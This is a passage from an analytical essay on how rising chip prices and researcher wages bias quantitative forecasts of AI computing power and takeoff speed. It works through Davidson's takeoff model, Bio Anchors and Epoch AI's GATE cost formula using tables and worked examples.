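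Total computing is the same however it is divided between the number of chips and the performance of each chip, as long as the two are measured consistently. But the division affects the forecast of each part. If some of the past growth in spending paid for better chips rather than more chips, chip production grew more slowly than spending, and research contributed more than the growth in FLOP per dollar suggests. Davidson expects these two corrections to largely offset each other.

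Prices can still affect the results through parts of the model that use sums of money. One is the ceiling on the world's annual spending on FLOP, which Davidson sets at 10 percent of gross world product. If chips cost 50 percent more than the model allows for, buyers would reach that ceiling with a third fewer chips. They would also reach it about two years earlier, since Davidson expects the share of world output spent on FLOP to grow at about 19 percent a year. This rarely matters because the simulations usually produce AI that can perform all cognitive tasks before spending hits the ceiling.

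The link from economic growth to spending is more important. Davidson calculates spending on FLOP as a share of world output, so when AI makes the economy grow faster, spending grows faster too. At constant chip prices, chip production must then speed up as well. Chip factories may not be able to expand that quickly, in which case part of the extra spending would only raise prices and the model would overestimate the amount of computing. By Davidson's estimate, automation has a significant effect on spending only once AI can perform about 45 percent of cognitive tasks, so this bias would appear late in the forecast.

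### Two other ways of treating prices

Davidson's model extends Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, usually known as Bio Anchors. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. In Davidson's summary of Cotra's central forecast, spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 percent of American GDP. FLOP per dollar also doubles every two and a half years until it nears a limit.

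The forecast treats the two trends as independent, so a faster rise in spending doesn't make chips more expensive in the forecast. If spending doubles in two and a half years, suppliers have time to build factories and the bias may be small. A user who assumes that spending triples in one year, without changing the other trend, would get the kind of overestimate shown in the worked example.

Epoch AI's forecast of how many large AI models developers will train also uses the same hardware price-performance in its conservative, median and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run. If the whole industry spent four times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one, and the supply elasticity were 3, it would get only 2.8 times as much computing power. Using the same price in every scenario therefore exaggerates the differences in computing power between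 them.

*GATE* takes a different approach, in which the cost of computing depends on how fast the world's stock of it grows. Dividing the total cost in its formula by the cost without any bottlenecks gives the factor by which rapid growth makes computing more expensive:

m = ((1 + a × x)<sup>χ</sup> − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing capacity that buyers add in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. The parameter a is the time it takes to expand production under normal conditions, and χ (the Greek letter chi) controls how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI sets a to 2 years, based on a study of 635 chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. It sets χ to 4, compared with 2 for ordinary equipment, because it considers the supply of AI chips very inelastic. If 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, these choices give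 the following costs.

| Capacity added per year, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after one year | Cost relative to no bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 2.3 times |
| 50% | +22% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | Doubles | 10 times |
| 150% | 3.3 times | 21 times |

GATE's formula avoids the error of converting a sudden jump in spending into computing at the price from before the jump. The price increase is also temporary, because costs fall again when the stock grows more slowly, whereas with a fixed supply elasticity the price stays high for as long as spending does. GATE's formula is therefore better suited to a shortage that lasts only until new factories open.

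However, the default numbers seem far too high to describe market prices. Epoch AI bases the initial value of FLOP per dollar on an H100 price of about $40,000, which buyers paid while the stock of AI chips was already growing rapidly. A cost factor of 10 would raise that price to $400,000. Work on buildings and power supplies could account for some of the extra cost, but not nearly that much. The $40,000 price already included the effect of any scarcity, so the formula partly counts it twice.

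The relative costs are more useful. When the stock's growth rises from 22 to 100 percent a year, each unit costs about 2.7 times as much (10 divided by 3.75). If the current growth rate were 22 percent, a forecaster could multiply the current market price by that factor. Epoch AI recommends GATE mainly for studying the general dynamics of automation and says its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

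### How many months does the price bias add?

In the worked example, the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.5, or 0.18 orders of magnitude. Dividing this by the speed at which effective compute grows gives the delay:

delay in years = log<sub>10</sub>(m) / orders of magnitude per year

At Davidson's initial pace of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the world would reach the forecast amount of computing three months late, and at the later pace of 0.4, just over five months late.

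The delay grows with the jump in spending. If spending is multiplied by S and the supply elasticity is e, a forecast that ignores the price rise is too high by log<sub>10</sub>(S) / (1 + e) orders of magnitude. The lower figure in each range below assumes growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the higher figure assumes 0.4.

| Increase in industry spending | Delay with an elasticity of 1 | Delay with an elasticity of 3 |
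|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4–7 months | 2–4 months |
| 10 times | 9–15 months | 4–8 months |
| 100 times | 17–30 months | 9–15 months |

These delays apply to forecasts that derive computing power from a budget, but not to Davidson's central forecast, which starts from the number of chips. The largest increases in the table would take years, and by then new factories would probably have raised the elasticity.

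A single laboratory could still face a large price increase if it tried to take over much of the market at once. Davidson considers a case in which one buyer arranges to buy most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and scales up the largest training run a hundredfold. Suppose a laboratory's share of the world's chips rises from 1 to 50 percent before anyone can make more. Everyone else is left with about half as many chips. If they buy 1 percent fewer chips for each 1 percent rise in price, the price has to roughly double. The laboratory then spends 99 times as much for 50 times as many chips, and a forecast based on its budget is 5 to 9 months too early. If the other buyers are half as sensitive to price, the price nearly quadruples and the error grows to 10 to 18 months.

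A single price jump and a gradual increase can have similar effects after five years but very different effects in the first year. The table compares a permanent 50 percent jump with a price that rises by 10 percent a year for five years.

| Time since prices began to rise | Delay after a 50% jump | Delay with a 10% rise each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3–5 months | About 1 month |
| 3 years | 3–5 months | 2–4 months |
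| 5 years | 3–5 months | 4–6 months |

If the 10 percent increases continued for another five years, the delay would double to between 7 and 12 months. A forecaster looking one year ahead can ignore a slow climb in prices but not a jump, while over a decade a slow climb may matter more. A jump that reverses within two years causes no error in a forecast for the tenth year, except through purchases that buyers skipped because of high prices and never made up.

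Davidson defines takeoff as the period between when AI can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and when it can automate all of them. A price jump before the first milestone delays both by about the same amount, so the length of takeoff hardly changes. A jump between the milestones delays only the second, which makes takeoff longer. If a shortage ends between them, takeoff becomes shorter.

In Davidson's simple model without AI automation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years, an average of 0.5 a year. A 50 percent price jump adds about four months, and five years of 10 percent annual increases add five months. If prices climb by 10 percent a year for the entire crossing, takeoff lasts almost nine months longer. With automation, the best-guess simulation crosses the same gap in about five years, an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, so the 50 percent jump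 adds less than three months. This last estimate is rough because having fewer chips also delays the automation of research tasks, which slows the research that would have produced more computing.

The uncertainty about the gap is far larger than any of these delays. Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and an error of one order of magnitude would change the length of takeoff by 1.4 to 2.5 years. In Davidson's simulations, the median takeoff lasts about three years, with an 80 percent range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. A moderate price bias is therefore a poor reason to reject this forecast. The bias matters more in a two-year forecast of how much computing a particular budget will buy, where a 50 percent error can exceed all the other uncertainty.

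### Forecasting from chips and power

A forecaster can avoid the price problem by estimating how many chips the world will make and how fast each one will be:

computing = number of chips × speed of each chip × time in use × share of peak speed achieved

The scarcest input limits how many chips can be used, whether that input is *wafers* (thin silicon discs on which a factory makes many processors at once), high-bandwidth memory, packaging or electricity.

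In a hypothetical year, factories can make 6 million processors as powerful as the H100, memory makers can supply enough memory for 5 million, and power companies can connect 6 gigawatts of new data centres. At about 1,530 watts per chip, 6 gigawatts can run only 3.9 million, so a forecast based on factory capacity alone would be more than 50 percent too high. If chips became 30 percent more energy efficient, the same power supply would run about 5 million, and memory would also limit the total.

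This method requires data on production plans, the share of working processors on each wafer, the power used by each chip, and construction delays. The database of AI chip sales in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, last updated in November 2026, contains estimates of computing power, power use and spending for many types of chip. These estimates are based partly on companies' financial reports, so chip prices can still affect the forecast. For example, a company that reports $80 billion in sales would have sold 2 million chips at an average price of $40,000, but only 1.6 million at $50,000. A forecaster who misses the price increase would overestimate the number of chips by 25 percent, the same error as before.

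The number of chips sold also differs from the number in use. Epoch AI warns that some new chips are not yet running and some old ones have worn out. Its sales data leave out several types of AI chip, including those Microsoft and Meta designed for themselves.

Davidson's forecast of chip production is an early example of this method. Davidson compared several continuous growth rates because there was little direct evidence about how quickly the industry could expand if demand were almost unlimited.

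| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry, 2012–2020 and 2018–2020 | 6–18% |
| Revenue of TSMC, 2011–2021 and 2019–2021 | 14–29% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War, most countries | 20–45% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% |

Davidson settled on 22 percent and would have been surprised by anything below 10 or above 40 percent. The comparison with munitions is probably too optimistic, because many wartime producers converted existing factories, which isn't possible for advanced chips. The first two rows measure revenue, so they include any increase in prices. Davidson argues that higher prices explain little of TSMC's growth, because the company's investment in factories and equipment was growing even faster, at 35 percent a year. But its workforce grew by only 8 percent a year. If a third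 of TSMC's recent revenue growth came from higher prices, its output grew by about 19 percent a year, not 29 percent.

The estimate of 22 percent covers all kinds of chips, and production of AI chips can grow much faster for a time by taking factory space from other products. Epoch AI's figures imply that the total performance of AI chips sold more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025, far more than better designs and a 25 percent increase in production could explain. Someone who applied the whole industry's growth rate to AI would have underestimated the available computing power by much more than price bias typically overestimates it. The faster growth can't continue once AI uses most of the suitable factory space.

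"One chip" is also an unreliable unit. A manufacturer can join two large processors in one package and sell them as a single chip, which doubles the performance per chip without improving the silicon. Davidson points out that a factory with a more advanced process may produce a different type of chip, so it is unclear whether the factory has made more chips or better ones. Counting performance per wafer solves part of this problem, but not for memory or power.

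Forecasting one laboratory's computing power requires an estimate of its share of the world's chips as well as a physical forecast for the world. If all buyers pay the same price, a laboratory's share of the chips equals its share of total spending. A laboratory that spends $30 billion in a $300 billion market gets a tenth of the chips, whatever the price. But Google gets its own chips at close to production cost, and some laboratories have long contracts at old prices. These buyers get a larger share of the computing than their share of spending, which leaves less for laboratories that pay current prices.

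Physical forecasts are most reliable for the next two or three years, when most of the factories that will supply the chips already exist or are under construction. After that, the number of chips depends on how many new factories companies build, which depends on the prices they expect to receive. A shortage that raises prices today can therefore increase production several years from now. A long-run forecast that fixes the growth of chip production in advance omits this response. Converting budgets into chips at a fixed price has a similar flaw, because it ignores the shortage.

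## How do rising wages bias forecasts of technical progress?

When researchers' pay rises, a given budget buys less research, which slows later improvements in chips and algorithms. The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster converts research into progress. A rule based on past spending already reflects past pay rises, so it may leave out only part of the effect.

### A model of research

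Davidson forecasts FLOP per dollar with the *semi-endogenous growth model*, a standard model of research in growth economics. In this model, technology improves because people do research, and further improvements become harder to find as the field advances. The core of the model is a single relationship:

A grows as R<sup>r</sup>

A is the level of technology, in this case FLOP per dollar. R is cumulative research input, meaning all the research that the field has ever done. Each time R doubles, A doubles r times, so the return to research is:

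r = growth of FLOP per dollar ÷ growth of cumulative research input

The value of r also shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of technology takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. That is 14 percent more research if r is 5.2 and 74 percent more if r is 1.25.

To estimate r, Davidson took Bloom and colleagues' figures for nominal spending on semiconductor research, extended them beyond 2015 and adjusted them for general inflation. All growth rates in the table are continuously compounded.

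| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970–2018 (both periods together) | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022 (graphics processors only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses the estimate for graphics processors, 5.2, as the current value. The full model then lowers r as chips approach physical limits.

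Davidson also has to estimate how fast research will grow once the world recognizes AI's value. American defence research grew by 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research spending grew by 19 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. Based on cases like these, he guesses that research input will grow by 17 percent a year. Multiplying that rate by 5.2 gives 88 percent annual growth in FLOP per dollar, a doubling about every nine months.

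Reaching that pace would take many years because r applies to cumulative input, which includes decades of earlier work. When annual research speeds up, that earlier work holds down the growth rate of the total. Davidson calculates that if the growth of annual spending jumps from 5 to 17 percent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing by more than 10 percent a year.

### What a general deflator does to r

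Adjusting research spending for general inflation makes a rise in researchers' real pay look like more research. Suppose that all research spending goes to pay, and that pay rose one percentage point a year faster than general prices between 2006 and 2022. Then one point of the 5.4 percent growth in research input was higher pay, and the true input grew by 4.4 percent. Dividing 28 by 4.4 gives an r of about 6.4. If pay rose two points a year faster than prices, r would be 8.2.

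The estimate of r rises because the same progress came from less research. Bloom and colleagues' wage-based deflator would have removed most of this error. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote about software that rising real salaries make the estimate of r slightly too low.

Faster pay growth can also look like a decline in research productivity. The estimate of r fell from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. If pay had risen at the same rate as general prices before 2008 and 2.2 percentage points a year faster afterward, the true value of r would have been 7.1 in both periods. There is no particular evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require data on chip researchers' pay.

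Chip prices also affect the estimate. If growing demand raised the price of a given chip by 2 percent a year, the underlying technology improved by 30 percent a year instead of 28, which raises r from 5.2 to 5.6.

### When the error cancels

An r that is too low doesn't necessarily make the forecast too low. Let a be the past growth of FLOP per dollar and g the past growth of research spending after general inflation. Higher pay absorbed a share s of that spending growth. In the forecast period, spending grows at G and higher pay absorbs a share t. The estimated and true returns to research are:

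estimated r = a / g

true r = a / ((1 − s) × g)

The forecaster multiplies the estimated r by G. Actual progress is the true r multiplied by the growth of real research, which is (1 − t) × G. Dividing the forecast by actual progress leaves:

forecast ÷ actual = (1 − s) / (1 − t)

If higher pay absorbs the same share of spending growth in both periods, s equals t and the error cancels. In the example, pay absorbed 1 of the 5.4 percentage points of spending growth, or 18.5 percent. The same share of 17 percent is 3.1 points, so real research grows by 13.9 percent. Multiplying by the true r of 6.4 gives 88 percent, the same as the original forecast.

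This cancellation is less reliable than the one for chips. A chip's price cancels when spending and FLOP per dollar use the same prices in the same year. For research, wages cancel only if higher pay absorbs the same share of spending growth in two different periods.

The share of spending growth that goes to higher pay depends on how easily the number of researchers can grow. If the supply elasticity is e, the share is 1/(1 + e), so a share of 18.5 percent corresponds to an elasticity of 4.4. That elasticity is reasonable for decades of gradual growth, but in a sudden rush it is probably lower, and a larger share goes to higher pay.

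### When a rush drives up pay

If higher pay absorbs half of the 17 percent growth in spending (an elasticity of 1), real research grows by 8.5 percent and FLOP per dollar eventually grows by 54 percent (8.5 × 6.4). The forecast of 88 percent is then too high by a factor of 1.6. Halving the forecast to 44 percent would overcorrect, because the estimated r already allows for some growth in pay.

Goolsbee's results for government research imply a smaller loss, between a quarter and a third of the extra spending. With a loss of that size, FLOP per dollar would grow by 72 to 81 percent.

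These are long-run growth rates, and the errors take time to build up. The table shows the increase in FLOP per dollar from the start of the rush, assuming spending had grown steadily by 5.4 percent a year until then.

| | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from spending | 6.3 times | 98 times | 88% |
| Actual, if pay absorbs 18.5% of spending growth, as before | 5.8 times | 70 times | 88% |
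| Actual, if pay absorbs 50% | 4.7 times | 29 times | 54% |

The middle row shows that the cancellation is exact only in the long run. If real research has been growing by 4.4 percent a year, the accumulated total equals about 23 years of research at the current rate, compared with less than 19 years if it has been growing by 5.4 percent. New research takes longer to speed up progress when the existing total is larger, and after ten years the forecast is still 39 percent too high.

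In the last row, the forecast is 35 percent too high after five years and too high by a factor of 3.4 after ten. If effective compute grows by 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, as in the earlier calculations, the five-year error is equivalent to a delay of two to four months and the ten-year error to a delay of nine to 16 months.

Rising pay is unlikely to absorb half of spending growth for a decade. Davidson assumes that equipment accounts for about 30 percent of the cost of hardware research. If equipment prices rise with inflation, researchers' pay would have to rise 12 percent a year faster than inflation to absorb that much, which would multiply their real pay by 3.4 in ten years. Such raises would attract many newcomers. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on all research, compared with about $70 billion on semiconductor research, and Davidson expects people to move in from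 physics, materials science and finance.

The bias could be much larger for a sudden increase in spending. Davidson worries that the model overestimates the lag because it leaves out a one-time jump in research budgets. If budgets doubled at once, cumulative spending would grow by 10.8 percent a year instead of 5.4, and the model would predict growth in FLOP per dollar of 56 percent. But with a first-year elasticity of 0.5, doubling the budget buys only 26 percent more research. FLOP per dollar would then grow by about 35 percent, so most of the predicted acceleration would not happen.

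### Dollars or researchers?

Davidson estimates r from inflation-adjusted dollars but says the forecast is of quality-adjusted inputs. If the 17 percent refers to actual research, the matching r is 6.4, and FLOP per dollar should eventually grow by 108 percent. Using the dollar-based r of 5.2 gives 88 percent, which is about a fifth too low, so the forecast, taken literally, is too pessimistic about technical progress.

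However, the evidence for the 17 percent is mostly growth in inflation-adjusted spending. If the figure is a forecast of spending, both numbers use the same unit, and the forecast is wrong only if there is a change in the share absorbed by pay. Davidson also argues that there are enough skilled people for the field to double every three to four years, which is a claim about the number of workers. The simulation treats the 17 percent as growth in labour and equipment.

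Treating a forecast of research spending as a forecast of the number of researchers creates two errors that can cancel out. Because spending growth includes higher pay, it overstates the growth of research and makes the estimate of r too low. In the long run, the errors cancel completely if higher pay absorbs the same share of spending growth as it did in the past. If it absorbs a larger share during a rush, the forecast of technical progress is too high.

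The mismatch is harder to avoid once AI systems do much of the research. Davidson measures their contribution by the effective compute they use, which doesn't include wages. If AI doubles the real research input, an r estimated from dollar spending understates the resulting progress.

### Higher pay or duplicated work?

Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much progress in a year, because some of them work on the same problems or have to wait for one another's results. Economists call this the *stepping on toes* effect. They usually represent it by raising the number of researchers, N, to a power λ (the Greek letter lambda) between 0 and 1:

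effective research in a year = N<sup>λ</sup>

If λ is 1, there is no duplication. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises effective research by only 41 percent.

Rising pay can produce the same relationship between spending and progress. The table compares two ways a doubled research budget could lead to disappointing results.

| | Higher pay | Duplicated work |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2 times | 2 times |
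| Pay per researcher | 1.41 times | No change |
| Number of researchers | 1.41 times | 2 times |
| λ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effective research | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |

With steady growth, and with r now meaning the return to effective research, the two effects combine as follows:

growth of technology = r × λ × (1 − s) × growth of spending

A forecaster can estimate only the product of r, λ and (1 − s) from data on spending and technology. Many combinations give the same product, so even a long data series can't show whether money went to higher pay or duplicated work. A forecaster who estimates λ from spending data and then also subtracts wage inflation counts the effect of rising wages twice.

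Future progress depends on whether higher pay or duplicated work is causing the loss. Training more researchers shrinks the loss as they enter the field if the cause is pay, but makes it worse if the cause is duplication. Once AI does the research, rising salaries are no longer a problem, but AI systems can still duplicate one another's work.

Davidson ranks the penalty for adding researchers in parallel as the third most important influence on takeoff speed, ahead of the return to software research. To separate this penalty from the effect of rising pay, forecasters need to count researchers, weighting each by their pay relative to other researchers in the same year. Even that count can mislead if a boom draws in less able people with the same job titles, because their lower output would look like duplication.

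### Software research

Davidson uses the same model to forecast how efficiently algorithms use computing power. The forecast starts from image recognition, where the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52 percent a year. Research input in computer vision grew by about 20 percent a year, which gives an r of roughly 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because general AI is probably harder to improve than image recognition, where researchers get clear feedback. With an r of 1.25, software efficiency grows by 31 percent when research input grows by 25 percent.

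The figure for research input comes from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted paper authors and weighted them by the average pay of scientists in their country. A pay boom limited to AI researchers would hardly change that figure, but the forecast of 25 percent is in inflation-adjusted dollars. This mismatch biases the forecast in the opposite direction from the one for chips, making it too high if pay rises sharply. If higher pay accounts for half of the 25 percent, software efficiency grows by only 16 percent.

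A small error in r can matter a great deal when r is close to 1. Suppose AI systems do all software research on a fixed number of chips. Each improvement lets the same chips do more research, but the next improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

One estimate in the *Takeoff speeds report* is very near this threshold. For a wide range of algorithms working on problems with a million data points, efficiency grew by 14 percent a year while research spending grew by about 10 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.4, which Davidson lowers by a third, to 0.9, because returns will probably be worse by the time AI can do the research. But the number of quality-adjusted researchers probably grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than spending. Using 8 percent instead of 10 raises the final estimate to about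 1.2. The size of the problem matters even more, since problems with a billion data points give about 1.7 before any correction for pay.

### When research also needs chips

Software researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which can take a lot of computing power. Estimating r from people alone means crediting them with progress that may have depended on additional chips. In Davidson's example, an r of 2.9 might have been half as large if the computing available for experiments had stayed constant.

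Once computing is included, its price matters at least as much as wages. The table shows an imaginary laboratory that initially spends 74 percent of its budget on computing and 26 percent on staff, the proportions at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Its computing capacity grows as fast as Korinek and McKelvey estimate for the United States in 2025. In one case the price of computing falls, as they estimate it did that year. In the other it rises, as it would if the rent of every chip model went up by 35 percent. In both cases, the laboratory hires 50 percent more researchers and pays each of them 30 percent more for the same work.

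| | Computing gets cheaper | Computing gets more expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | −23% | +4% |
| Computing capacity | 3.1 times | 3.1 times |
| Number of researchers | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Total spending, after 3% general inflation | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Real research input | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| r estimated from spending | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| r estimated from real input | 1.1 | 1.1 |

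The last two rows assume that better algorithms multiply the output of each unit of computing by 2.8 each year, the figure used in Korinek and McKelvey's measure of training output. They also assume that inputs had been growing at the same pace for several years. These values of r are illustrations, not estimates for 2025 or 2026, because the 2.8 comes from an earlier study and part of Anthropic's computing serves customers.

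Researchers' pay rises equally in both columns, but spending understates the growth of research in one and overstates it in the other. Correcting only for wages would lower both growth estimates, which would make the understatement worse.

A jump in pay or chip rents can also distort a software forecast almost immediately, much sooner than it would distort a hardware forecast. The latest year accounts for about 60 percent of all the research ever done when research input multiplies by 2.6 each year, but only about 5 percent when it grows by 5.4 percent a year.

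Growth in computing can also make software progress look faster than it is. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a critique of Davidson's work, compares two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which most language models now use. Under its formula, switching from an LSTM to a transformer has the same effect as multiplying computing by about 2.8 in a training run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but by almost ten in a run of 10<sup>24</sup>. The same invention becomes more valuable as training runs grow, without any further research. Crediting the whole gain to researchers therefore makes the estimate of r too high.

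### Can chips replace researchers?

The estimate of the imaginary laboratory's real input also assumes that prices are good weights for chips and people. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with computing can respond to higher pay by running more experiments with fewer people, but if it needs both in fixed proportions, the scarcer input limits how fast its research can proceed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which laboratories raise computing per researcher when pay rises by one percent relative to the price of computing. In its baseline model, computing and researchers are strong substitutes. In an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to zero, so neither can replace the other. The two results have opposite implications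 for wage inflation. If experiments are the bottleneck, a pay rise that left a laboratory with a tenth fewer researchers would do little harm, as long as those remaining could keep its chips busy with useful work.

The study describes its data on wages and research computing as limited, and errors in the wage data directly affect this elasticity. Suppose pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of computing, and computing per researcher rises by 20 percent, so the elasticity appears to be about 2. If half of the pay rise went to hiring abler researchers, the relative price of a given amount of research work rose by only about 5 percent. Computing per unit of that work rose by about 14 percent, and the elasticity is nearly 3.

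AI agents make it harder still to treat research as a single input with a single price. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates human labour, the computing that runs experiments and the computing that runs AI agents, and a shortage of any of the three can limit research. If agents can do only some of the work, running more of them adds less and less unless the number of people grows too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with AI taking over more of them as it improves, but the paper leaves out the computing needed for experiments.

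In models of this kind, the agents' output depends on the people who do the remaining tasks, so those people can become much more valuable without becoming more able. Their pay may then rise with the number of agents, and a forecaster should not count that rise as additional labour.
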